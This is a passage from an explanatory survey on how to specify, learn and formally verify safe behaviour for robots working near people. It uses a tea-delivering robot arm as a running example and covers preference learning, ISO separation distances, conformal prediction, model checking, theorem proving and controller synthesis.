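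The unknown weights multiply one another, so the expressions are not linear in the weights. If "always" applies to an "and", for example, a margin *m* appears as *w*ₜ × *w*₁ × *m*. Taking logarithms turns this product into the sum log *w*ₜ + log *w*₁ + log *m*. The program treats each log *w* as an unknown, and log *m* is known from the recorded behaviour. A logarithm always increases with its input, so taking logarithms doesn't change which terms are smallest and largest or how the paths rank. Whole-number variables then record which term is smallest or largest.

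A negative number has no real logarithm, so the method first has to remove terms with the wrong sign, a step the paper calls structural pruning. Suppose the tea arm's delivery margin is −0.40 m at one reading, −0.10 m at the next and 0.03 m when the cup arrives. "Eventually" takes the largest value, so the two negative readings can't affect the result under any positive weights, and the program can delete them. It repeats this through the whole formula, keeping only the parts whose sign matches the overall result. If a path violates the formula, every remaining value is negative, so the program uses the logarithms of their absolute values and swaps "smallest" and "largest". The paper proves that neither pruning nor taking logarithms changes which weights are best.

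In the robot-navigation experiment, a simulated robot had to visit one of two regions within 10 seconds and reach a third within the next 10, while avoiding a forbidden square. The researchers generated ten paths from random weights, grouped them into five pairs and assigned a preference to each pair. They then made a second set of preferences by reversing one and a third by reversing all five. Each set led to a visibly different path, which shows that the method responds to a change in a single preference. However, the researchers did not collect the preferences from people, and the paper gives no accuracy figure for this test.

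In the second experiment, the researchers trained a formula to rank Formula 1 drivers by starting position, laps completed, lap times, pit stops and the gap to the car ahead. They trained it on the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races at Monza, tested it on the 2025 race, and measured the share of driver pairs it put in the right order. They repeated the test with lap times removed from the formula. The comparison method picked the best of 10,000 random sets of weights, and its figures are averages over 1,000 repetitions.

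| Drivers included | Formula | Training: MILP / random | Test: MILP / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | Full | 92.9% / 86.7% | 81.7% / 82.5% |
| Finishers only | No lap times | 93.9% / 86.7% | 81.7% / 82.5% |
| All | Full | 85.3% / 81.2% | 85.3% / 78.8% |
| All | No lap times | 90.2% / 81.3% | 64.7% / 78.9% |

The MILP always fitted the training races better, even though a four-hour time limit meant its weights might not be optimal. On the new race, it did clearly better than the random average in one case and much worse in another. Weights that best fit a person's past answers may therefore predict the next answer poorly, especially if the formula leaves out something important. This evidence is indirect, because a finishing order isn't a person's preference.

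### Ranked rules

A weighted formula still lets a safe path trade some clearance for some speed. If the people responsible want to forbid such trades, they can rank the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a system of this kind that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a behaviour violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Behaviour *x* is at least as good as behaviour *y* if:

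for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, *x* violates some higher-priority rule less than *y* does

When every rule has its own place in the ranking, this works like alphabetical order. The highest rule on which two behaviours differ determines which one ranks higher. Lower rules only break ties, so they matter only if ties are common. If the tea arm's top rule were "as far from the face as possible", a path with one extra millimetre of clearance would beat a much gentler one. If the rule measured only the shortfall below 0.30 m, every path that keeps that distance would score 0, and the choice could then depend on the person's wish for a slow approach.

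In one of the paper's examples, a car comes up behind a stationary vehicle. It can stop, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. The rulebook ranks "don't get stuck" above both "keep in lane" and "leave clearance" but doesn't rank those two against each other. Both ways of passing are therefore better than stopping, but neither is better than the other. When the researchers ranked clearance above lane-keeping, the planned path crossed the boundary. With the order reversed, it stayed within the lane.

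A rulebook does not forbid any behaviour outright. If every option breaks the top rule, the robot picks the one that breaks it least. This helps in an emergency, when the robot has to choose among bad options, but it also means that ranking a rule highly does not guarantee that the robot will follow it. The auditor has to check separately that the robot never breaks a safety requirement in the conditions for which it was approved.

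The ranking can also determine whom the robot hits. In one simulation, two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the other vehicle at a higher speed.

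Ranked rules suit requirements that outsiders need to read and debate, but the list may get long. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

### Goals that nobody can compare

Some preferences depend on the order of events. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) gives the example of a bee-like robot that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most wants it to pollinate the tulips first and then at least one other kind. The worst result is pollinating nothing, only daisies or only orchids. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds without starting with tulips both rank in between, and the supervisor can't compare these two results with each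 other.

Being unable to compare two results is different from liking them equally. If the supervisor liked them equally, a small improvement to either one would make it the better choice, but it might not if the supervisor couldn't compare them. A reward can't represent two results as incomparable, because it gives every result a number and any two numbers can be compared.

A preference automaton represents preferences between sequences of events. It consists of states, an alphabet of events, a rule for moving between states when an event occurs, a starting state, a set of ranks and a partial order on those ranks. Each state has one rank. To compare two sequences, a program runs both through the automaton and compares the ranks of the states where they end. For example, "tulips, daisies" ends in a top-ranked state and "daisies" in a bottom-ranked one. "Tulips" and "daisies, orchids" end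 in states whose ranks have no order between them.

Learning such an automaton takes a lot of data. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether an automaton with at most *k* states fits a set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and recovers the smallest correct automaton if the data contain enough of the right comparisons. In tests on the bee robot, they generated random event sequences and had a program compare each with a third of the others. With 100 sequences, and so more than 1,500 comparisons, the algorithm found the correct automaton in 3 of 10 trials. Karagulle and colleagues found that even 50 pairs could overwhelm people. Preference automata therefore suit tasks with a few distinct stages, where an engineer can write most of the automaton by hand.

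### Spoken preferences with a separate safety layer

People would rather tell a robot what they want than answer dozens of questions. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes a single instruction, such as "hand me the screwdriver, with the handle pointing towards me". A large language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) turns the instruction into a sequence of actions, a set of short Python functions and the settings of a safety controller. Each function returns *F*, an estimate of the probability that a movement will satisfy the user. A separately trained model estimates *Q*, the probability that the robot can carry out the movement.

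The planner maximises the product of all the *F* and *Q* values, whereas many earlier systems used a weighted sum. Suppose one plan is certain to please the user if it works but has only a 0.1 chance of working, and another scores 0.5 on both. The first plan has the higher sum (1.1 against 1.0), but the second has the higher product (0.25 against 0.10). Choosing the second makes more sense because a failed handover won't please the user.

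The controller enforces safety separately from the language model's preference functions. In one mode, it guarantees that the robot stops completely before any contact with a person. A second mode permits contact at low speed, and a third keeps contact forces low. A badly written preference function can't switch the controller off, but the language model also selects the mode, and a poor choice could allow contact where the user expected none. An auditor should check which modes the model can select for each task.

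Eighteen people, 16 of whom had experience in robotics, tried the screwdriver handover on a real robot. 83% agreed that the system took their preferences into account, and 94% preferred it to an earlier planner that ignored how the robot moved. That comparison mostly shows that people like to receive a screwdriver handle first. The participants then gave their own instructions, and 67% preferred the result to the standard handover, so personalising the robot brought no clear benefit for the other third. Everyone chose the intermediate or expert speed setting over the beginner one, which is weak evidence about what a nervous first-time user would want.

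The researchers also tested the preference functions in simulation on 15 object-arranging tasks, three times each. All 45 attempts produced working code, and the plans matched handwritten preferences much better than those of the two comparison methods. Vague requests caused the most problems, such as placing an object "as far left of the table as possible". When a request was unlike any example in its prompt, the language model tended to return a made-up preference instead of none. Each query took about 29 seconds, longer than the tea arm took for its whole delivery.

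### Where the encodings fail

A preference may depend on something that nobody listed. Suppose the person at the table dislikes having the cup pass over a laptop, but the engineer recorded only clearance and speed. If two paths have the same margins and only one crosses the laptop, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50% chance that the person will choose either one, however strongly they prefer the path that avoids the laptop. Their answers then look random, but an auditor can check whether they are by asking the same questions twice, as Karagulle and colleagues did in their stop-sign study. If the person answers consistently and the model still predicts badly, the model is probably missing a feature.

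More flexible reward functions can represent features that the engineer didn't think of, but they tend to need far more data, as Biyik, Huynh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. One way to learn more from each user is to ask for demonstrations before comparisons, as Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) did in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*.

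Preferences also change with the situation. Someone who wants a full cup to arrive slowly may want the empty one taken away quickly. Sadigh and colleagues warn that a learned reward depends strongly on the situations the robot met in training, so answers about full cups may not show what the person wants for empty ones. In a logical formula, an engineer can add a condition for the situation, but only if someone has foreseen it and the robot can detect it. The Formula 1 formula, for example, ignores lap times while the safety car is out. *Text2Interaction* instead lets the user give a new instruction, so the user has to notice the change.

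People who share a robot may want different things. Suppose the person in the chair always picks the slower path and a carer always picks the faster one. If an engineer pools equal numbers of their answers, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with a speed weight of zero, so the robot ignores speed, which neither person asked for. The engineer could instead record only the rankings on which both agree and leave the rest unranked, as rulebooks and preference automata allow, but where they disagree the planner then applies whatever default its programmer chose. For cars, Censi and colleagues want regulations that follow an informed public debate to set the priorities that concern safety and liability. Households have no equivalent process, and the studies of WSTL and *Text2Interaction* both fitted the robot to one person at a time, so they provide no evidence on how to handle disagreement.

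People sometimes prefer something unsafe. Drivers may like to roll slowly through a stop sign, and a tea drinker in a hurry may want the arm to cut past their face. A reward learned from comparisons will favor the unsafe behavior if enough answers support it, but WSTL cannot, because no positive weights rank the unsafe path first. The learning program fails to match that answer and fits as many of the others as it can. An auditor should ask for a list of the unmatched answers, because they show which limits people are likely to try to get around.

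## Modelling the person and setting physical limits

Any guarantee about a robot near people depends on assumptions about how those people move. The tea arm's distance rule, for example, needs a limit on their speed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe the standard technique, assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers verify a system only for inputs that satisfy a stated specification, and here those inputs come from the person.

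Engineers can assume the worst case about how a person will move, allowing for any movement up to a maximum body speed. They can instead use a probabilistic predictor, which estimates where the person is likely to be. A conformal predictor also makes a forecast, but its margin of error is based on the predictor's past errors.

### Everywhere the person could be

A reachable set contains every state that a person or robot could occupy within a given time under stated assumptions. Suppose a camera locates a hand at point *p* with an error of at most *e*, and the hand cannot move faster than *v*. After *t* seconds, the hand must be at some point *x* with:

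‖*x* − *p*‖ ≤ *e* + *v* *t*

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses a maximum hand speed of *v* = 2.0 m/s from ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machinery. In the 0.4 s that an arm might need to react and stop, the hand could move up to 0.8 m in any direction. The volume the hand could reach grows with the cube of the time, so an arm that stops in half the time has to avoid about one-eighth the volume.

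To check a planned movement, a program works out the region that each part of the person's body could occupy until the arm comes to rest. It does the same for each part of the arm, whose regions are much smaller because the arm follows a planned path. If no body region overlaps an arm region, the moving arm cannot hit the person. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) used this analysis to make an arm stop completely before a person came within its range.

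The exact reachable set is usually impossible to compute, so programs use a larger set that contains it. That approximation is on the safe side, but the assumed limit on the person's speed may be too low. *HumanHalo* (2025), which describes a planner for small aircraft flying near people, states that its human regions are valid only for movements within given limits on speed and acceleration. Someone who trips and falls towards the table may exceed those limits.

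### The separation distance

Robot safety standards turn the worst case into a minimum distance between the person and the robot. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, gives the calculation, and the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, refines it. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use a version that amounts to:

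*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v* *t*ᵣ + *v*²/(2*a*) + *C* + *Z*

The person approaches at speed *v*ₕ while the robot reacts for *t*ᵣ seconds and brakes for *t*ₛ seconds. The robot starts at speed *v* and slows down at a constant rate *a*. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the protected zone before the sensor detects it, and *Z* allows for measurement error. (Bajrami and colleagues combine *C* and *Z* into one term.)

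Suppose a second person walks towards the tea arm at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed given in ISO 13855. The arm is moving at 0.5 m/s and needs 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to brake. The values for the arm are illustrative.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.640 |
| Arm moves before reacting | 0.5 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.050 |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.5 m/s × 0.3 s ÷ 2 | 0.075 |
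| Intrusion allowance | assumed | 0.200 |
| Measurement uncertainty | assumed | 0.100 |
| **Total** | | **1.065** |

The arm therefore has to start stopping when the second person is still 1.065 m away. The person's walking accounts for 60% of that distance, so a faster reaction helps more than the arm's short travel suggests. Halving the arm's speed with the same brakes cuts the total to about 0.74 m, mostly because the arm stops sooner. But a person running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in 0.4 s and could reach the arm before it stops.

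Bajrami and colleagues used cameras to record where people walked around two factory robots. A smaller protected zone means people passing by trigger fewer stops, but the robot may have to run more slowly to stay within the formula. Their program replays the recorded movements against each permitted zone and recommends the one that wastes the least time. For one robot, it reduced the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity across the two sites rose by 9% on average, though two sites are too few to establish a typical gain. The method is still a good model for an auditor because the recordings influence only the choice among zones that already satisfy the worst case, so a camera error can reduce productivity but cannot make the zone too small for the formula.

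### When contact is part of the task

The person in the chair cannot stay 1.065 m away from the gripper and also take the cup from it, so for a handover the designer has to limit how hard the robot can hit or squeeze someone.

ISO/TS 15066 set limits on force and pressure for different areas of the body, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated that specification. The pressure limits came from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. These limits therefore represent the onset of pain, which is well short of serious injury. They may be too high for a frail person with thin skin, and they don't cover scalding by hot tea.

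A robot needs limits on both force and pressure because the same force can be harmless or painful depending on the area of contact. A force of 100 N produces a pressure of 25 N/cm² through a flat gripper pad of 4 cm², but 400 N/cm² through a corner of 0.25 cm².

It also matters whether the body part can move away. A simple estimate treats the flesh as a spring of stiffness *k* and sets the energy of the collision equal to the energy stored in the spring:

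½ *μ* *v*² = *F*²/(2*k*), so *F* = *v* √(*μ* *k*)

Here *μ* = 1/(1/*m*ₐ + 1/*m*ₕ), where *m*ₐ is the moving mass of the arm and *m*ₕ is the mass of the body part. Suppose an arm with a moving mass of 4 kg hits a 0.6 kg hand at 0.5 m/s, with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. The peak force is about 99 N if the hand is free to recoil. If the table traps the hand, *μ* rises to 4 kg and the peak force to about 274 N, not counting any further push from the motors. The standards therefore treat trapping separately from a brief impact and allow less force for it. An auditor can check the estimate by having the arm strike a force and pressure gauge at the highest speed allowed during a handover.

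Some shields apply such limits while the robot moves. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm et al., 2024) describes a shield that permits contact while the robot's kinetic energy is below the limits for pain and injury.

### Predicting the movement

Worst-case regions are large because they cover sudden movement in any direction, even when the person's hand is resting on the table. A probabilistic predictor uses the person's recent movements to forecast where each part of the body will go. It often produces a mean position and a covariance matrix, which describes how far and in which directions the true position is likely to differ from the mean. If the errors follow a normal distribution with that covariance, a standard formula gives a region that contains the true position 99.99% of the time.

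Real errors may not follow the assumed distribution. In *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025), standard methods for forecasting hand movements one second ahead were off by more than 0.18 m on average. The paper's own predictor was considerably more accurate, but its 99% interval contained the hand slightly less than 99% of the time.

Conformal prediction doesn't require assuming a shape for the error distribution. Suppose an engineer records 99 tea deliveries and, in each one, measures how far the person's face is from the position forecast 0.4 s earlier. The 95th smallest of the 99 errors is 0.08 m. On the next delivery, the gripper stays at least 0.38 m from the forecast position, which keeps it at least the required 0.30 m from the face if the forecast is off by no more than 0.08 m.

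This gives 95% coverage, meaning a 95% chance that the face is inside the region. The next delivery will produce a hundredth error. If the 100 errors are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99 exactly when its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95/100. (Ties can only raise this probability.) Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, prove the general rule for *n* past errors:

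P(new error ≤ *k*-th smallest past error) = *k*/(*n* + 1)

For a failure probability α, the engineer takes *k* = (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. The rule works even with a poor predictor, though the region is then larger. But it requires the next delivery to resemble the recorded ones in every respect that affects the errors. Independent recordings of the same person, arm and task would meet this condition.

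The guarantee is also weaker than "95% safe" might suggest:

- It is an average over possible sets of recordings. As *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, the coverage from any single set follows a Beta distribution. With 99 errors, its standard deviation is about two percentage points, so an unlucky engineer could easily end up with 92%.
- High coverage takes a lot of data. A bound with 99.99% coverage needs at least 9,999 past errors.
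- It applies to one forecast at a time. If a robot forecasts five moments with 95% coverage each, the chance that all five are right could be as low as 75%. Huang and colleagues extend their bound to several people by subtracting 5% for every person at every moment. With ten people and five moments, the result is below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

### What the smaller regions cost

Thumm and colleagues compared all three kinds of model on Human3.6M, a public dataset of recorded human movement. They forecast the positions of 13 joints at ten moments over 0.4 s, with a target miss rate of 0.01% for each joint at each moment.

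| Model | Median volume of a region | Misses per joint and moment | Forecasts with at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, 2.0 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 0.0005% | 0.29% |
| Normal distribution | 0.011 m³ | 0.68% | 18% |
| Conformal | 0.090 m³ | 0.016% | 1.3% |

The typical conformal region is a sphere with a radius of 0.28 m, compared with 0.55 m for the worst case, which leaves an arm much more room to work near someone. The normal distribution gave the smallest regions but missed 68 times as often as intended, so it is unsuitable for a safety requirement. The conformal model also missed slightly more often than its target, possibly because the researchers calibrated it on recordings of one person and tested it on another, and two people's errors may not be exchangeable.

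The worst-case method might perform less well in a kitchen than the table suggests, because the researchers removed all movements faster than 2.0 m/s from the test data. The experiment therefore can't show how often people exceed that speed. Even with those movements removed, the worst-case regions occasionally failed to contain the person, since the system also has to estimate the person's starting position.

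A missed forecast is dangerous only if the robot is where it could hurt someone at the time. Thumm and colleagues simulated people at random positions around a working robot and estimated, with 99.999% confidence, at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just under the 10⁻⁶ required for a safety level that designers commonly aim for with collaborative robots. The estimate assumes that the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. A carer's robot might spend far longer near someone, so an auditor should compare this figure with the robot's actual schedule. Thumm and colleagues also point out that certification requires safeguards as well as a low failure rate, such as protection against hardware and software faults.

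Higher coverage can slow a robot down. Huang and colleagues had a simulated robot cross a space with ten simulated people, 100 times per method, replanning after every step. With a margin calibrated in advance on crowds without a robot, the forecasts covered people's movements 82% of the time, and the average trip took 11.25 s. Calibrating the margin on simulated people who reacted to the robot's current plan raised coverage to 90%, with an average trip of 11.33 s. A third method, which adjusted its margin cautiously after every error, reached 96% coverage, but its average trip took 12.95 s, 15% longer than with the first method.

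The extra coverage did not make the trips safer in this test. The robot reached its goal without a collision in all 100 trips with the first method, 97 with the second and 96 with the third. Differences this small could be chance, but large margins could also explain them. Large margins can leave the planner with no permitted path, and the robot then follows an old plan that may no longer be safe. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of collisions and failed plans as well as the coverage.

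### How the assumptions fail

People react to the robot. Suppose the engineer calibrates the predictor while the tea arm moves slowly and finds that people's faces stay close to the forecast. The margin is therefore small, so the engineer speeds the arm up. People now flinch, and the recorded errors no longer reflect how they move. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated this problem with a car and a pedestrian who moved away from it. The target coverage was 90%, but the coverage of a margin calibrated only once fell to nearly zero. The test was harsh because the researchers deliberately used a predictor that ignored the pedestrian's reaction. In a second simulation, with small flying robots trained to avoid one another, no method caused a collision.

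Their remedy is to enlarge the margin before each change to the robot's policy:

new margin ≥ latest calibrated margin + *β* × size of the change

The constant *β* limits how strongly people can respond to a change in the robot's actions. With *β* included, coverage stayed at its target in both simulations. The researchers had a known model of the pedestrian, but nobody has a reliable *β* for someone who is startled while drinking tea. The practical alternative is to change the arm's speed in small steps and record new errors after each step. If a manufacturer increases a robot's speed in a software update but keeps the old calibration, an auditor can find the problem by comparing the dates of the update and the calibration.

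Familiarity changes people more slowly. The person in the chair may sit back until the cup is on the table in the first week, but after three months they may reach for it while the arm is still moving. Kress-Gazit and colleagues warn that people change over different periods, from tiring within a day to gaining or losing ability over months, and call for monitors that detect such changes. Their article sets out a research agenda and does not measure how quickly people lose their caution around robots. Neither Thumm and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues followed anyone getting used to a robot in their experiments.

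People also differ in ability, but the available recordings cover a narrow range of people. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) tested a robot with ten men who averaged 22.9 years of age and already trusted mobile robots. Errors recorded with them would be a poor guide to the errors for an 80-year-old with a tremor, whose hand might make small, quick movements unlike any in the predictor's data. The auditor should compare the people in the calibration data with the robot's intended users and ask for separate miss rates for each group, because an overall rate of 5% could combine 2% for most users with 30% for a few.

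The surroundings can also change after calibration. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, give traffic density, visibility and social norms as examples, and state that the usual conformal guarantees then fail. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can help but may not catch much. The one Thumm and colleagues built removed only 2 of 436 failed forecasts in their main test, although those recordings were similar to the training data, so there was little for it to detect. Their system also assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, so the second person walking up to the tea arm would need separate protection, such as a sensor that enforces the 1.065 m distance.

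The most direct check is to count how often the error exceeds the model's bound. If the tea arm's conditions have not changed, about 5 of the next 100 deliveries should produce an error above 0.08 m. The probability of 15 or more is below 1%, even allowing for chance variation in the original 99 recordings. An auditor who finds 15 therefore has good reason to think that the person, the robot or the room has changed. For a worst-case model, the equivalent check is to look for any recorded movement faster than the assumed maximum.

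Some robots recalibrate continuously, which can hide such a change. As the person becomes bolder, the margin grows and the miss rate may return to 5%, so the auditor has to check the size of the margin over time. Recalibration also gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits only the long-run average miss rate. A robot could meet a 5% limit over a month even if most of its misses came in the week when a grandchild was visiting. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) reports that an earlier recalibrating method's coverage was sometimes too low when pedestrians moved in new ways. Replacing its circular regions with ellipses, which can stretch in the direction where errors are largest, raised average coverage by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points and reduced the regions' area by 60%.

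Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, designed a crowd-navigation robot whose limit includes the robot's own lapses. Over a long run, the share of moments at which the robot comes too close to someone is at most:

target miss rate + a term that shrinks with time + share of moments with a missed person or no certified action

A missed person is one the robot's sensors fail to track. An auditor needs an independent camera or observer to count missed people, because the robot cannot record someone it never detected. "No certified action" means that neither the planned movement nor any fallback, including braking, passed the safety check. The robot can log each time this happens, and the auditor can read the total from the log.

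## Proving properties of the design before the robot is built

An engineer who has formal requirements and stated assumptions about the person, such as a maximum speed for the face, can start work on the proof. The proof needs only a model of the design, so working on it can reveal a mistake before anyone builds the arm. If the design is too complicated for model checking, theorem proving or synthesis, the engineer can still search a simulation for the run that comes closest to breaking a requirement.

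### Searching every state

One small part of the tea arm's controller stops the arm at the step when the camera loses the person's face, and moves it towards the table at every other step. The safety requirement is G(lost → ¬moving), which means the arm never moves while the face is lost. Each state records whether the arm is moving and whether the camera sees the face, so there are four possible states. The camera may lose or find the face at any step, and the model doesn't include how likely that is. Leaving a choice open like this is called nondeterminism.

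A basic model checker works as follows:

1. Put the starting states in a queue.
2. Take a state from the queue and check whether it violates the requirement.
3. Work out every state that could come next. Add the new ones to the queue, and record which state led to each.
4. Repeat until a state violates the requirement or the queue is empty.

The tea arm starts still, with the face visible. One step later, it is either moving with the face visible or still with the face lost. In the second case, the camera may fail to find the face again on the next step. The controller reacts only at the moment of loss, so it now moves the arm, which is a violation. The checker traces the recorded steps backwards and prints the counterexample (still, visible), (still, lost), (moving, lost). The dressing robot's "upon" requirement left the same gap.

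If the engineer changes the rule so that the arm stays still whenever the face is lost, the search reaches only three states before the queue empties. This is a proof because the checker has examined every state the model can reach.

A liveness requirement such as F cup_delivered takes more work to check, because no single state can violate it. The counterexample is a path into a loop that the model can repeat forever without delivering the cup. To find one, the checker turns the negated requirement into a small automaton, runs it alongside the model and searches for such a loop. The corrected tea arm has one, because it waits forever if the camera never finds the face again. The change that made the arm safe therefore also allowed it to fail at its task. The engineer can add an assumption that the camera always finds the face again eventually, but must then find out whether the real camera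 does.

The number of states grows very quickly with the number of facts in the model. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations, so many checkers store large sets of states as compact formulas, and engineers merge similar states. Merging can produce false alarms. If one merged state covers every distance from 0.25 m to 0.35 m, the checker may report a counterexample, a path that breaks the 0.30 m rule, even though the arm never comes closer than 0.32 m. Webster and colleagues describe a remedy called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which a program checks each counterexample against the detailed model. If the counterexample is false, the program splits the merged states and searches again.

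### When the answer is a probability

To use a probabilistic model checker, the engineer assigns a probability to each step of the model. Suppose each attempt to hand over the tea succeeds with probability 0.90, fails harmlessly with probability 0.08 and ends in harmful contact with probability 0.02. After a harmless failure, the arm tries again. This model is a Markov chain, a Markov decision process with no actions to choose between. The requirement limits the chance of ever making harmful contact to 0.02, written P≤0.02[F contact] in PCTL.

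Each attempt on its own meets the limit. To find the chance of contact over the whole task, *p*, the checker solves an equation. Contact either happens on this attempt or follows a retry, which puts the arm back where it started:

*p* = 0.02 + 0.08*p*, so *p* = 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.022

The task as a whole therefore breaks the limit. No single path is probable enough to exceed the limit, so the counterexample is a set of paths. Contact on the first attempt has a probability of 0.02, and contact after one retry has a probability of 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0016. Together they come to 0.0216, which is already above the limit.

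The engineer could forbid retries, but the chance of delivering the tea would fall from 97.8% to 90%. The alternative is to reduce the chance of contact on each attempt to 0.0184. The limit may also be far too high. At three cups a day, a contact probability of 0.022 per delivery gives a 37% chance of at least one harmful contact within a week, if deliveries are independent.

The calculation also assumes that a retry is no riskier than a first attempt. If the person gets impatient and reaches for the cup, so that contact has a probability of 0.05 on every retry, the total rises to about 0.024. The checker can't detect this because the chain has only one state for "attempting" and doesn't record earlier failures.

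An engineer who doesn't know how often the person will reach early can use a Markov decision process, which leaves that choice open. Waiting has the outcome probabilities given above, while reaching early has probabilities of 0.80 for success, 0.14 for a retry and 0.06 for contact. The checker finds the choices that make contact most likely. Here, that means reaching early every time, which gives *p* = 0.06/0.86, or about 0.07. This bound holds for any mixture of the two behaviours, but it is more than three times the figure for a person who always waits.

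Statistical model checking handles models too large even for this by running them many times at random and counting the violations. Chakraborty and colleagues cite work by Lestingi and colleagues, who applied it to service robots and modelled both people and robots as automata that include continuous quantities. A standard bound requires about 18,400 independent runs to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. A margin of 0.01 would be nearly useless for the tea arm, whose limit is only 0.02.

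### Continuous motion

A real arm moves smoothly, so its distance from the face can take infinitely many values. Theorem proving can cover all of them at once by finding a quantity that the motion can't reduce.

Let *d* be the distance from the gripper to a face that stays still, *v* the arm's speed towards it and *a* the rate at which the brakes slow the arm. During braking, *d* falls at the rate *v*, and *v* falls at the rate *a*. Now consider the distance that will be left once the arm has stopped:

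*E* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

While the arm brakes, *E* changes at a rate of −*v* + (*v*/*a*) × *a*, which is zero, so *E* stays constant. Because *d* is never smaller than *E*, an arm that starts braking when *E* is at least 0.30 m never comes closer than 0.30 m. A quantity or condition that the system preserves in this way is called an invariant.

The controller also needs a rule for when to brake. Suppose it makes a decision every *T* seconds and lets the arm continue at speed *v* only if:

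*d* − *vT* − *v*²/(2*a*) ≥ 0.30

If the condition holds, the arm can travel for another *T* seconds and *E* will still be at least 0.30 m. If it doesn't hold, the arm brakes to a stop and *E* does not change. *E* is at least 0.30 m at the start, so by induction it is at least 0.30 m after any number of decisions. An arm that moves at 0.25 m/s, brakes at 1.25 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 s must start braking if it is less than 0.35 m from the face.

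If the person's face can approach at up to 0.5 m/s, it can cover another 0.15 m in the 0.3 s that the arm needs to react and stop, so the threshold rises to 0.50 m. The theorem also becomes weaker, because the person can keep leaning in after the arm has stopped. It now guarantees only that the gripper is at rest before the distance falls below 0.30 m, not that the distance stays above 0.30 m.

The proof holds for every positive speed, braking rate and decision interval, whereas a model checker using a grid would have to repeat its search for each combination. Software checks each step of the proof, but a person often has to supply the invariant, which is much harder to find for an arm with six rotating joints than for motion along a line. *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) attributes the rarer use of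 theorem provers to the expertise needed to operate them.

### Building the controller from the specification

Synthesis treats the task as a game in which the robot must meet the specification whatever the person does. For a safety requirement, the program starts with the set of all safe states and deletes every state from which the robot can't guarantee staying in the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to delete.

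Suppose the space in front of a motionless face is divided into 0.10 m cells, and the arm must stay at least three cells away. At each step the arm can change its speed by at most one cell per step, up to a maximum of three, and it then moves at the new speed. In the first round, the program deletes the state "four cells away at speed 3", because even if the arm slows to 2, it ends up two cells away. In the second round, it deletes "five cells away at speed 3", because slowing to 2 leaves the arm three cells away at speed 2, a state that the first round also deleted. The deletions then stop. "Six cells away at speed 3" survives, but the arm must brake immediately from there. The resulting controller allows the robot, in each surviving state, to take any action that leads to another surviving state. If the person can move, an action is allowed only if it leads to a surviving state for every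 movement the person could make.

If the program deletes the starting state, no controller can meet the specification in this model. The engineer then knows, before anyone programs the arm, that it needs better brakes or that the requirement needs a stronger assumption.

The computation required rises steeply as the model becomes more detailed. Dividing the range of each of an arm's six joints into 100 intervals gives 10¹² positions, before the model includes any speeds, the cup or the person. Running time also grows with the length of the formula, doubly exponentially in the worst case for unrestricted LTL. Many engineers therefore use a restricted form called GR(1), in which a set of assumptions about the surroundings implies a set of guarantees about the robot. The running time for GR(1) grows only polynomially with the number of states.

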